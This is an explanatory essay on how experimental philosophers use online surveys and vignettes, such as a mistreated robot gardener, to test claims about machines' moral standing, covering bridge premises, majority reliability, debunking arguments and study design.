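# Testing normative claims about machines with online experiments in experimental philosophy

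## What the method is and which claims about machines it tests

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to harm a machine that says it suffers. Some think the answer depends on whether the machine can feel anything. Others think people could only ever judge by its behaviour, or that the answer depends on how people live with it. Experimental philosophers present such cases to people with no training in philosophy, usually through online questionnaires, and use their answers to test parts of these arguments.

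A questionnaire can test only parts of a normative claim about machines. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, imagines a humanoid robot that works as a household's gardener and talks with people fairly fluently. Its owner regularly treats it badly when the mowing or weeding falls short, and the robot, because of its design, then shows convincing signs of distress. Torrance asks whether the robot really feels pain, and whether it is all right for the owner to behave this way. Even if a thousand people said that the robot feels pain, we would learn very little about whether it does. But a researcher can find out whether people believe that it feels pain, whether they think the owner does wrong, and whether they would condemn her even if they were sure that it felt nothing. Torrance remarks that it might be natural to call the treatment wrong if, and in so far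 as, it causes distress. A survey is a sensible way to find out whether most people do find that natural.

### The moral vocabulary

An entity has moral standing, or moral status, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, explains moral status by saying that there are ethical limits, not just practical ones, to how we may treat the entity. That alone is too broad, because there are also ethical limits to how we may treat a painting in a museum, yet nobody thinks that slashing the painting wrongs it. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, includes the missing condition by describing beings with moral status as those that matter in moral decisions for their own sake.

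A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that can do wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) separate the debate about whether machines can be patients from the older debate about who is responsible when machines cause harm. Questionnaires have to separate them too, because a participant who blames a chatbot for bad advice is treating it as an agent, which doesn't show whether the participant thinks anyone could wrong it.

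A normative claim is a claim about what ought to be done or what matters morally, such as "The owner ought to treat the robot better." "Most people think the owner ought to treat the robot better" is a descriptive claim, and it could be true even if the owner were doing nothing wrong. Surveys support descriptive claims, so an argument from survey results to a normative conclusion needs a further moral premise.

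### What experimental philosophers do

*Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026), the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, characterises the practice as the use of systematic observation to test empirical claims, or claims about how the world is, that arise in philosophical theorising. Some writers on free will, for instance, have asserted that ordinary people are natural incompatibilists, meaning that they think nobody acts freely in a universe where the starting conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In 2006 Nahmias and colleagues described such a universe to 86 participants. In it a woman called Jill steals a necklace, and steals it again each time the universe starts over. 66% of participants said she did so of her own free will. Later replications found a notably lower figure, and philosophers continue to debate what ordinary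 people think, now using evidence of this kind.

Experimental philosophy does systematically what philosophers have long done informally. Frank Jackson, who gives ordinary intuitions a central place in philosophy, suggested that it is generally enough to consult one's own, or perhaps to try a case out on one's students. But students who vote by a show of hands may be influenced by their friends' votes, or by the teacher counting them, who often also marks their essays. Experimenters try to remove such influences by giving each participant a separate questionnaire and recruiting people over whom they have no authority. They also use statistics to estimate how far a sample's answers carry over to a larger population.

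The definition includes studies that don't use surveys. To find out whether studying ethics makes people behave better, Eric Schwitzgebel checked how often books had gone missing from 32 academic libraries. Ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books from other parts of philosophy.

Most of the studies that bear on machines ask people to judge a described case. Philosophers call these judgements intuitions, and researchers use them in different ways. Sytsma and colleagues think that most work in the field aims to explain why people judge as they do. A well-known example is Joshua Knobe's story of a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When it was beneficial, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.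 Researchers have replicated the result many times and still disagree about its cause.

A smaller body of work concerns the worth of intuitions as evidence. Researchers in the "positive program" survey intuitions to give philosophers' appeals to them better support. Researchers in the "negative program" try to undermine such appeals by showing that judgements vary with things that should make no difference to the philosophical question, such as the respondent's culture or the way a case is presented. Machery and colleagues asked participants to suppose that the logician Gödel had stolen his theorem from a man named Schmidt. Participants then said whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if all he has heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. Of the Western participants, 56.5% chose the man who stole the theorem, compared with 31.5% of the East Asian participants. Direct replications have given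 mixed results, though the difference reappears when the question is clearer.

The robot gardener story could serve any of these purposes. Suppose a researcher gives the robot a human voice in one version and a synthetic voice in another, and more people condemn the owner when the voice is human. She might want to explain why people sympathise with some machines and not others. She might instead argue that a tone of voice cannot affect what we owe to a robot, so these judgements are poor evidence about its standing. Another researcher might find that nearly everyone condemns the owner whatever the voice, and offer that agreement as support for the view that the robot has standing. The questionnaire could be identical in all these cases, so one has to read the argument around it to tell what sort of study it is.

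### What philosophers claim about machines

The standard approach to moral standing starts from properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) reject this approach in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, where they set out its form: a certain property is sufficient for moral status, this entity has the property, so this entity has moral status. For Torrance, the most important property is the capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering, and whether a being has it is an objective fact that a whole society could get wrong. People might show great concern for robots that are not sentient, or deny it to robots that suffer. In an earlier article, *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, he considered an "organic view", on which computer-controlled humanoids are unlikely to be sentient because sentience requires biological forms of self-organisation and self-maintenance. He thought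 the view might be mistaken but deserved to be taken seriously.

People who tie moral standing to a property disagree about which property matters. Chalmers holds that moral status requires consciousness but not the capacity for pleasure or suffering, so a being could matter for its own sake without ever feeling good or bad. An experimenter could describe a conscious machine that cannot feel pleasure or suffering and ask lay participants whether they object to destroying it. Their answers would show whether ordinary thinking about moral standing is closer to Chalmers's view or to the view that suffering is what counts, but not whether any actual machine is conscious.

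Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like an entity widely agreed to have significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status. He allows that sentience may ultimately ground our duties, but argues that behaviour (in a broad sense that includes observable brain activity) is our only access to anyone's inner life, so it must be sufficient evidence for practical purposes. In *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), Danaher responds to Henry Shevlin's rival proposal that we ask whether a machine is cognitively equivalent to beings we already recognise as moral patients. He also says there that his own strategy will work with any psychological property that might ground moral status.

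He also states that ethical behaviourism is not an empirical thesis, since many people would disavow it. A survey in which most participants refused moral status to a perfectly lifelike robot therefore would not refute his main claim. But he relies on at least two claims that researchers could check. First, his argument applies to robots that resemble entities whose moral status people widely agree on, and researchers can measure how widely people agree and about which entities. Second, he remarks that inference from behaviour is the most important source of our everyday knowledge about the moral status of others. If people turned out to rely mainly on what a thing is made of, and to consider its behaviour only afterwards, he would have to restate that part of his case.

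Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reverse the properties approach by arguing that moral standing arises in social relations. In their view, we first respond to another being as someone who matters, and only afterwards "find" in it the properties that seem to justify the response. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and describes encountering an "other" that makes a demand on us before we know what it is. Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture, which shape how we see an entity before we ascribe any status to it. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) treats verbal and non-verbal languages of suffering as a key to understanding why people care about robots, which bears directly on a machine that says it suffers.

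The claim that response comes first and properties second gives experimenters a good deal to study, since it is partly about the order in which human minds do things. The two philosophers themselves ask for empirical studies of how people construct moral status, and they cite the experiments of Lima and colleagues with AI-generated art as one beginning. Sven Nyholm grants that Gunkel is probably right about the order, but he still thinks that mental properties play an important part in determining which treatment is appropriate. No such study could refute this reply, even if it showed that Gunkel is right about the psychology.

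Survey results may not settle whether a robot has standing, even if the relational view is true. Torrance reads that view as saying, roughly, that there is no correct answer beyond the attitudes and practices a society comes to accept. Public attitudes would then partly determine whether a robot has standing, whereas for Torrance they are only opinions about it. But Coeckelbergh insists that status established through language and practice becomes a social fact and is not a matter of what individuals happen to believe. Several hundred strangers who each rate a story alone at a screen are a rather poor substitute for a social practice.

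In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Kate Darling (2015) argues for protecting social robots whether or not they have standing. Her thesis, as Lima and colleagues summarise it, is that society should protect them from cruelty so as not to promote cruelty between humans. This rests on a causal claim about behaviour, so asking people whether they believe it would be a poor test. Researchers would have to observe what people do after they have mistreated a robot, much as Schwitzgebel used missing library books to study behaviour. Darling's argument also complicates surveys on the other views, because a participant who wants the gardener's owner stopped may be thinking of the owner's children rather than the gardener.

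Joanna Bryson accepts that people could build machines with some claim to moral status but argues that they should not. According to Lima and colleagues, she thinks creating such systems would inevitably conflict with a coherent ethical system. Of all these positions, hers is the least suited to experiments. Researchers can ask the public whether companies should be free to build machines that suffer, but the answers can't determine whether an ethical system is coherent.

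### How an online study runs

Suppose a researcher wants to test the link that Torrance found natural between the robot's pain and the wrongness of the owner's conduct. She writes two versions of a vignette (a short description of a case), identical except that the robot feels pain in one and nothing in the other. She already takes a side by writing the second version, because Danaher denies that anyone could have evidence that a being which behaves just like us feels nothing. She may stipulate it anyway, but some participants will share his doubt and ignore the stipulation without saying so.

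She then posts the study on an online panel, a pool of people who take studies for pay through a platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Participants read a short notice and give their consent, and software randomly assigns each one to a version of the story. They read it and rate how far they agree with a statement such as "The owner wrongs the robot", often on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They usually also answer a few questions to check that they were reading and understood the case, and to record details such as age and gender. Once enough people have finished, she compares the average ratings of the two groups.

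The feature she varies, here the robot's pain, is the independent variable, and the rating she measures is the dependent variable. Because she assigns participants at random, older people, dog owners and science fiction readers should end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so a difference in the ratings probably comes from the difference in the stories. Nichols and Knobe used this design to return to the question about free will. They described a deterministic universe to 41 participants and asked one group, in the abstract, whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions; 86% said no. The other group read about a particular man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and only 28% said he was not fully responsible. With 41 people, the two groups can still differ by chance, and sample sizes in the field have grown since.

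A simpler design is enough if the aim is to learn how many people give each answer. Nahmias and colleagues, for example, gave all 86 of their participants the same story about Jill. Researchers also cannot randomly assign some differences between people, such as whether they own a robot. They can still compare owners with non-owners, but if the owners are kinder to the gardener, living with a robot may have changed their minds, or kinder people may be more likely to buy robots.

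## What lay judgements can show about a normative claim

Suppose 85% of participants agree that the owner wrongs her robot gardener. This result describes what people think, and descriptive premises alone do not entail a normative claim. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume.

Experimenters can accept the gap between scientific findings and moral conclusions and still continue their work. Even Joshua Greene, who has used brain scans to criticise some moral theories, accepts it. In a passage that *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* quotes, he agrees with *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), by his critic Selim Berker, that a valid moral conclusion from scientific research always needs at least one moral premise from outside science. Greene denies only that this makes the science irrelevant.

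A bridge premise is a normative premise that links what people judge to a conclusion about what is so or what ought to be done. Researchers can easily leave it unstated, in which case readers have to identify it before asking whether it is true.

### How far a majority is evidence

One bridge premise would serve every survey at once: what most people judge is probably true. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when this holds. Take a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, put it to 501 people who don't influence one another, and suppose that each has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority is right if at least 251 of them are, and the probability of that is

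P = Σ C(501, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(501 − k), summed from k = 251 to k = 501,

where C(501, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 501. The sum comes to about 0.99. Each person does barely better than a coin, but with so many of them luck hardly matters. One expects about 276 right answers with a standard deviation of about 11, and the majority goes wrong only if the number falls to 250 or lower.

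If each person instead has a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because people tend to make a common mistake on the question, the same calculation gives the majority about a 1% chance of being right.

In both cases the researcher sees roughly 276 people on one side and 225 on the other, so she can't tell from the tally which case she is in. If she had asked about capital cities, she could look up the answers and find out how accurate her participants were, but she can't look up the answers to questions about robot gardeners. A bigger sample would only make the majority more reliably right in one case and more reliably wrong in the other.

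The calculation also assumes that people make up their minds independently. Suppose instead that the 501 participants took their views about robots from three films, 167 people from each, and that each film has a 55% chance of being right. Then the majority is right only if at least two of the films are, and the probability drops from 99% to about 57%. Participants who answer alone can't copy one another, but they may already have taken their views from the same sources.

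Large majorities have been badly wrong about moral standing before. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that many people, and in some cases almost everyone, once believed that women had a subordinate role or that "white" people were superior. They add that people may one day see our habit of putting humans before animals as a similar prejudice. A survey finding that most people held those earlier views would have given no reason to think the views were right.

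So a researcher needs a bridge premise that fits her argument. Lay judgements and reactions can support at least five kinds of argument, some of which don't require the majority to be right about anything.

### Testing an empirical premise

Many moral arguments contain a plain claim about cause and effect, and this is where an experiment can do most. One can set out Darling's argument for protecting social robots as follows:

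- Empirical premise: People who are cruel to robots become crueller to other people.
- Bridge premise: Society ought to prevent conduct that makes people crueller to one another, if it can do so at a reasonable cost.
- Conclusion: Society ought to prevent cruelty to robots, if it can do so at a reasonable cost.

To test the empirical premise, a researcher could randomly assign some participants to smash a robot and others to handle it gently, then observe how each treats a stranger. If those who smashed the robot treated the stranger worse, Darling's premise would gain support. If there was no difference, it would lose some support, though perhaps not much, because half an hour in a laboratory is a poor guide to how kicking a household robot every day for years would affect a child. If smashing the robot made people gentler, the same bridge premise would give society no reason to stop them.

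None of these results would be evidence for or against the bridge premise. Someone who thinks the law may punish only people who have actually harmed somebody could accept that cruelty spreads and still oppose the ban.

Questionnaire answers are direct evidence for a premise only if the premise is about what people think or feel. Suppose someone argues that beating a robot in a public park is wrong because it distresses onlookers and we shouldn't distress people without good reason. Onlookers' reports of distress are then the right kind of evidence. Danaher's premise that people widely agree about the moral status of certain entities is also about what people think. In these arguments, it doesn't matter whether each participant has a 55% or a 45% chance of being right about robots, because the empirical premise is only about what people think or feel.

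### Testing a claim about the ordinary concept

Philosophers like to have common sense on their side, and they often state what "we" would say about a case without asking anyone. An argument of this sort about machines might go:

- Empirical premise: Competent speakers who have thought about the matter deny that anyone can wrong a thing that feels nothing.
- Bridge premise: The debate about machines concerns wronging in the ordinary sense, so whoever departs from that sense owes us a reason.
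- Conclusion: Whoever claims that we can wrong an unfeeling machine owes us a reason to change the concept.

The bridge premise here is about how philosophers ought to argue, so the conclusion only places a burden on one side and leaves open whether that side can meet it.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a test of this kind. Robert Nozick discussed the view that we may sacrifice an animal whenever this does more good overall, but that people have rights against being treated this way. Philosophers have assumed that this Nozickian View is common sense, and even Shelly Kagan, who rejects it, finds it intuitive. But the experiments suggest that most people are "deontological all the way down", meaning that they also see limits on sacrificing animals for the greater good. Kagan had argued that those who accept such limits for people should extend them to animals in a weaker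 form, and ordinary thinking is already fairly close to that.

The finding takes away an advantage that the Nozickian View seemed to have. It doesn't show that the view is false, and the researchers doubt that such evidence can conclusively settle large questions in ethical theory. Kagan rejected the view because he thought nobody can sustain so sharp a line between humans and other animals, and the study makes that reason no stronger or weaker. A researcher could test in the same way whether common sense treats machines as things we may sacrifice for any gain, using a case in which someone destroys one conscious machine to save several.

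Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argues that surveys can't test claims about ordinary concepts at all. One of his targets is a study in which Shaun Nichols told undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students said that John really understands that it is wrong. The result seems to count against the view that, under our ordinary concept of a moral judgement, anyone who makes one must feel some pull to act on it.

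According to Kauppinen, when philosophers claim that "we would say" something, they mean that competent users of the concept would say it if they considered the case in good conditions and let only the meaning of the words affect their answer. They aren't predicting what most people will answer in a survey. He calls such considered answers robust intuitions and contrasts them with the surface intuitions that surveys collect. To show how far the two can differ, he borrows Saul Kripke's example of people who tend to forget to carry when they add large numbers. We say that these people mean addition and get it wrong, not that they have another concept of addition, and they would most likely agree if we pointed out the mistake.

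Answers can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. If someone says that he had lunch voluntarily yesterday, the sentence can be true but still suggest that his lunches are not usually voluntary. A participant might reject the sentence because of that suggestion. Similarly, a participant may tick "The owner wrongs the robot" only to convey that the owner is a nasty person, because the form gave her no other way to say so.

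Kauppinen argues that a researcher who tries to fix this by excluding participants who haven't grasped the concept must already have a view of what the concept is, which she can't have got from the survey. She could also sit down with each participant, ask for reasons and point out similar cases. Kauppinen approves of that, but considers it a return to the old Socratic method and no longer experimental philosophy in the new sense.

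Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2022) have since tested part of this in *On Second Thought*, which reports five studies with more than 1,800 participants in total. People primed to reflect carefully made the same judgements as people in the usual conditions. This is good evidence against the idea that participants would answer differently if they slowed down. It is weaker evidence against Kauppinen, because people who reflect alone might still miss a mistake that they would notice if someone challenged their answer.

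Kauppinen seems right that a percentage alone doesn't reveal a concept, but he gives up on surveys too quickly. He allows that misleading suggestions are a problem in practice, not in principle. A researcher can let participants say separately that the owner is nasty, and can ask a smaller group to explain their answers. If a clear majority denies that anyone can wrong an unfeeling machine, and still denies it after rewording and questioning, that counts in favour of the claim about the concept. An equally clear and persistent majority the other way would count against it. If the answers split evenly, people may have two concepts or a vague one, and then neither side can claim that the ordinary concept supports it.

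### Judgements as evidence in reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers want to use lay judgements as evidence about morality itself. The usual framework for this is reflective equilibrium, which grew out of a decision procedure for ethics that John Rawls outlined in 1951. One begins with considered judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, one gives up whichever seems less secure. In the "wide" version, relevant background theories have to fit as well. Moral views gain justification through this process because they come to support one another.

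An argument from a survey would then look like this:

- Empirical premise: People from many different backgrounds judge, on reflection, that the owner wrongs a robot that feels pain.
- Bridge premise: If many people share a considered judgement, and nobody has traced it to prejudice or error, it gives some support to principles that agree with it.
- Conclusion: There is some support for the principle that we can wrong whatever feels pain.

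Savulescu and colleagues accept roughly this bridge premise. They hold that intuitions about cases can justify moral views, that this justification lapses if someone shows that the intuition comes from bias, and that agreement across cultures strengthens it. Judgements that vary between groups of respondents therefore have less support. Peter Singer would reject the premise. He thinks our particular moral judgements probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that some group once needed to survive, so it would be best to forget about those judgements.

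Savulescu and colleagues reply to Singer that many ethical theories, arguably all, rest on some intuitions. These intuitions usually belong to a handful of moral philosophers, whose backgrounds and psychology may be peculiar. They warn that if we ignore the public, we risk exchanging the tyranny of the majority for "the tyranny of the unusual few". This is a good reason not to rely on philosophers alone, but it doesn't make the public reliable, and the 45% case remains possible for both groups.

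Kahane, in *The Armchair and the Trolley*, argues that if our moral intuitions are reliable, psychological evidence should play a surprisingly significant role in justifying moral principles. Ethicists often start from intuitions about cases and try to uncover the principles implicit in them, and he argues that in doing so they make assumptions about psychology. Suppose most of us feel that the robot gardener's owner does wrong, and a philosopher proposes that this is because the robot is in pain. That is partly a guess about what produces the feeling, and we can test it by comparing responses to the two versions of the story, with and without pain. If people condemn the owner just as strongly in both, they weren't responding to the pain, and their judgement, however reliable, gives no special support to a principle about pain. They may have been responding to the owner's rage, in which case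 the judgement would support a principle about self-control.

Here too, results can count against a theory, for example if it implies that the owner does nothing wrong and nearly everyone who has considered the case disagrees. That disagreement doesn't refute the theory, because reflective equilibrium also allows one to give up the judgement, and a defender with strong independent arguments will do that.

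Lay disagreement with a normative theory can count less against the theory than it seems to. Leslie Cannold gave a group of women vignettes about growing a foetus outside the womb. The views of the pro-choice women didn't match those of philosophers who treat abortion as a right to have the foetus removed, and she concluded that the dominant moral theory was irrelevant to women's moral needs. *Why bother the public?* calls this hasty. As far as anyone knows, nobody had shown these women the theory, so she couldn't know how they would have responded to it. The theory came out of repeated argument, challenge and revision. A survey collects people's judgements before they go through that process, and those judgements may change once somebody argues with them.

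People's judgements may also change when nobody has argued with them. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that people gave incompatible verdicts on the same moral dilemmas a few days apart, without any new information or reason to change. Incompatible verdicts about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If you would probably judge a case differently in a few days, it is hard to see why you should trust your judgement now. The same worry applies to real decisions, such as which of several patients should get the only ventilator.

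A single survey can hide how many people change their minds. Suppose 70 out of 100 participants condemn the owner on Monday. By Thursday, 15 of them have changed their minds, and so have 15 of the 30 who excused her. A survey on either day would find that 70% condemn her, although 30 people have contradicted themselves. The researcher would notice this only by asking the same people twice. The percentage is good evidence of how opinion is distributed, but much weaker evidence of participants' considered judgements.

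### Discrediting a judgement

One can set out the case against judgements that follow the robot's voice in the same way:

- Empirical premise: People condemn the owner more often when the robot has a human voice than when it has a synthetic one.
- Bridge premise: The sound of a robot's voice makes no difference to what we owe it, and judgements that follow irrelevant features are poor evidence.
- Conclusion: To that extent, these judgements are poor evidence about what we owe the robot.

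The best-known argument of this form comes from Greene and Singer. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but far fewer think it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Greene and Singer argue that we react emotionally to harm that is "up close and personal", that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore discount our judgement against pushing.

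Berker points out that Greene and Singer had to judge from the armchair that closeness is morally irrelevant, since no brain scan showed it. He also doubts that closeness explains people's judgements. Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant lazy Susan in a trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will then ram into a bystander and kill him. This is about as close and personal as pushing a man off a bridge, yet Kamm finds it permissible. If researchers do find out what distinguishes the cases in which people object, that feature may look morally relevant.

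Berker's most serious objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. Once we ask whether a judgement responds to the right features of the world, it hardly matters which parts of the brain were active. This objection is weaker against vignette experiments than against brain scans. An experimenter who changes only the robot's voice finds out which feature of the story people respond to, and the argument needs that information. But she also needs the other half of the bridge premise, that the voice is morally irrelevant, and many would reject it. Participants may take a human voice as a sign that the robot can feel, in which case they are responding to its apparent capacity for pain. Coeckelbergh, who emphasises languages of suffering, need not agree that the voice is irrelevant either. To use the result against him, the researcher would have to assume that his view is false.

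Her case is easier to make for features that nobody defends as relevant. The robot's standing can't depend on whether participants read its story before or after a story about a dog. Sometimes the feature belongs to the person judging. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* considers the suggestion that people believe in objective moral truths because they want to punish wrongdoers. People who badly want to punish would want to even if there were no such truths, so if this desire leads them to a true belief, they are right only by luck.

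How much such a finding discredits a judgement depends on the size of the effect. If 80% condemn the owner when the robot's voice is human and 72% when it is synthetic, the voice accounts for eight percentage points and does not explain the other 72. It also depends on whether the opposite judgement is open to a similar objection. Berker makes this point about Greene and Singer, since opponents can argue that the judgements Greene and Singer favour ignore morally relevant features. A researcher who wants to discredit sympathy for robots should also check whether people become indifferent for equally bad reasons, such as the story calling the robot a "unit". If neither the voice nor the wording changes anyone's judgement, the attempt to discredit the judgement has failed, though the judgement may still be wrong for another reason.

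### Judging whether the public would accept a policy

Governments may have to decide how people are allowed to treat robots before philosophers agree on anything. Surveys can then serve a different sort of argument:

- Empirical premise: Most people would support a law against abusing social robots.
- Bridge premise: In a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, unless the support rests on prejudice or the policy exploits a minority.
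- Conclusion: There is some reason to pass the law.

Savulescu and colleagues argue that policymakers should take public preferences about self-driving cars into account without simply copying them. They draw on the Moral Machine study, which gathered over 40 million data points from people around the world deciding whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Participants preferred, among other things, to spare more lives, the young over the old, people of high social status over people of low status, and females over males. Savulescu and colleagues hold that a law without public support can still be legitimate in a democracy if the public had a part in making it, but that public support for a policy counts in its favour when a government is choosing between policies.

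In their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, policymakers first discard preferences that depend on the order or wording of the questions. They also make sure that participants understood the issue, had time to think and represent the whole population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what people do. In surveys of pregnant women, fewer than 45% said that they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Policymakers then test the remaining preferences against the main ethical theories. The preference for sparing females fails, because a utilitarian has no reason to count sex, and someone who didn't know whether she would be a man or a woman would want an equal chance for both. The preference for sparing the greater number passes, because utilitarians share it, and so would someone who didn't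 know which of the people in the accident she would be. Where theories conflict over a popular preference, the authors admit that they have no ready method for deciding.

They also hold that public attitudes should play a much greater role where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is consensus. The standing of machines looks like a clear case of such disagreement, so on this approach a survey about robots should carry a good deal of weight, but it would need to be detailed. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu criticise referendums because they often produce coarse results that miss people's reasons. A vote for a robot protection law, for example, would not show whether voters cared about robots, children or property.

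A result is evidence for the law if support is broad, remains after the screening and fits several ethical theories. Broad opposition is evidence against it, and so is support that disappears when people learn what they would lose under the law. Of about 2,000 respondents in an earlier study, 76% wanted cars to save the most lives. But their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families was around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them.

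None of this settles whether the robots have standing, and if they do, the bridge premise becomes harder to apply. Savulescu and colleagues share John Stuart Mill's worry about majorities that exploit minorities. A machine that could suffer would be affected by the policy more than anyone, but the polls would not include its views.

### Whether experts would judge better

Many philosophers respond to findings that lay judgements are fickle by appealing to their own training. On this "expertise defence", studies of laypeople don't undermine philosophers' use of intuitions, because philosophers are unlikely to be swayed by irrelevant features of a case. If that were so, a researcher interested in reflective equilibrium should perhaps survey philosophers instead of the public.

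Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They gave professional philosophers and a comparison group of non-philosophers trolley cases in different orders. They also used a version of a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people and one must choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. One wording states how many people will be saved and the other how many will die, but the outcomes are the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 72% chose the certain outcome when the wording was about people saved, and 22% did when it was about deaths. The philosophers in the later study also showed substantial effects of wording and order, and were no less susceptible than the comparison group. Those who claimed expertise on these issues did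 no better, and making people pause to think about the case didn't help.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) report a large online study with results somewhat more favourable to philosophers. They tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected even the ethicists, though the ethicists had a slight advantage over the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann consider the question of expertise in moral philosophy far from settled. A defender of philosophers' expertise can also say that philosophers show their skill when they argue about a case, comparing it with others and working out what a verdict commits them to, and that a questionnaire gives them no chance to do this. That may well be true, but it defends philosophical argument and gives us no reason to trust a philosopher's immediate verdict more than anyone else's.

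Another reason to doubt that anyone is an expert on machines is the lack of feedback. People usually learn to judge cases well when they find out soon afterwards whether they were right. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, and a forecaster who predicts a dry day sees whether it rains. Nobody gets comparable feedback about the robot gardener. An engineer can test whether its display of distress works as designed, but not whether it feels any distress. Someone who has lived with a robot for ten years knows its habits well but has never had a guess about its feelings confirmed or corrected. If Danaher is right that behaviour is our only access to inner lives, that person has seen more of the evidence than most of us, but has no independent way to check their interpretation of it.

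Philosophers get feedback from colleagues, who point out when their verdict on a robot doesn't fit what they said earlier about infants or insects. This helps them become more consistent, but consistent views can still be wrong. Researchers can also give lay participants some of this feedback by showing them the strongest objections to their answers, asking again, and reporting both sets of answers.

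## Turning a philosophical claim into an experiment

Philosophers rarely state their claims in a form that a questionnaire could test. To test one, a researcher has to quote it, work out what it implies about people's judgements, write down the assumptions that connect the two, choose what to vary and what to measure, and say in advance which result would count against it. The claim that moral standing depends on sentience and not on appearance is a good one to practise on because many people hold it and it is harder to test than it looks.

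### From the claim to a prediction

Experimenters do best to start from the words of someone who holds the claim, because it is easy to paraphrase a claim into something more convenient to measure. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, write: "Moral status is conferred by mental abilities alone." They hold that any being with subjective experiences is a moral patient, and that its other features matter only insofar as they bear on its mental abilities. On this view, a robot's face can still be a clue to whether it feels anything, so an experiment showing only that people treat faces as clues would not contradict the claim.

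An experiment can test whether people's judgments fit this claim. If they do, people who believe that two robots feel the same should think it equally wrong to harm them, however different they look. And people who believe that only one of two identical-looking robots can feel should think it worse to harm that one.

To turn a philosophical claim into a questionnaire, a researcher needs linking assumptions, premises that connect the claim to a measurable prediction. Sytsma and colleagues explain that Schwitzgebel's count of missing ethics books needed two such assumptions, that people's behaviour reveals how ethical they are and that stealing library books is unethical. Anyone who believes that studying ethics makes people more ethical can reject one of these assumptions. Schwitzgebel and his collaborators have therefore tried other measures, such as whether ethicists clear up their rubbish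 after talks and how promptly they answer students' emails. The results have mostly been similar, though students who studied the ethics of eating meat did eat less of it.

For the robots, the list might be:

- Participants believe what they read about the robot's feelings, and believe it as readily of a metal box as of a robot with a human face.
- The description of the body doesn't change what they think about anything else, such as how clever the robot is.
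- When they call it wrong to harm the robot, they mean that it wrongs the robot, and are not thinking of what the robot cost.
- They understand "feels pain" as the researcher does.

Sytsma and Kevin Reuter told 57 people about soldiers who are seriously injured in battle, show no sign of pain and deny feeling any until the battle is over. Most participants (70.2%) preferred the description in which the soldier has a pain but doesn't feel it, although philosophers have usually assumed that people ordinarily think pain cannot exist unfelt. If a story merely says that a robot "has pains", some participants may conclude that it feels nothing, so it is safer to write that the robot feels them.

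The researcher can now vary whether the robot feels pain or feels nothing, and whether it looks like a human being or a metal box, which makes four versions of the story. She randomly assigns 200 people to each version and asks them to rate how wrong it is to harm the robot, from 1 to 7. If people judge by sentience alone, the averages might be about 5.5 for both robots that feel pain and about 2.5 for both that feel nothing.

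Before she collects any data, she has to say how large an effect of appearance would count against the claim, because some small difference nearly always turns up. She might decide that the results count against the claim, as an account of ordinary thinking, if the human-looking robots score more than half a point higher on average, or if pain makes less than half a point of difference. If she registers this plan publicly (preregistration), she can't change these thresholds unnoticed after seeing the answers.

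She also needs enough participants to rule out a sizeable effect if she finds no clear difference. Suppose the ratings within each version have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the human-looking robots average 0.1 points higher. With 800 participants, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so she can rule out a difference of half a point. With 80 participants, it runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so she couldn't tell whether looks make no difference or quite a large one.

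### What each kind of study can test

A claim about how many people think something needs only a descriptive study, in which everyone answers the same questions. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, for example, reports how 1,736 people on a Polish online panel rated ChatGPT. Reuter and Sytsma's descriptive study needed only a single story about soldiers, because it tested philosophers' assumption that hardly anyone would accept that a pain could be unfelt. But a descriptive study can't test a claim that one thing depends on another. If 80% of people condemn harming a human-looking robot that feels pain, they may be responding to its pain or to its human appearance.

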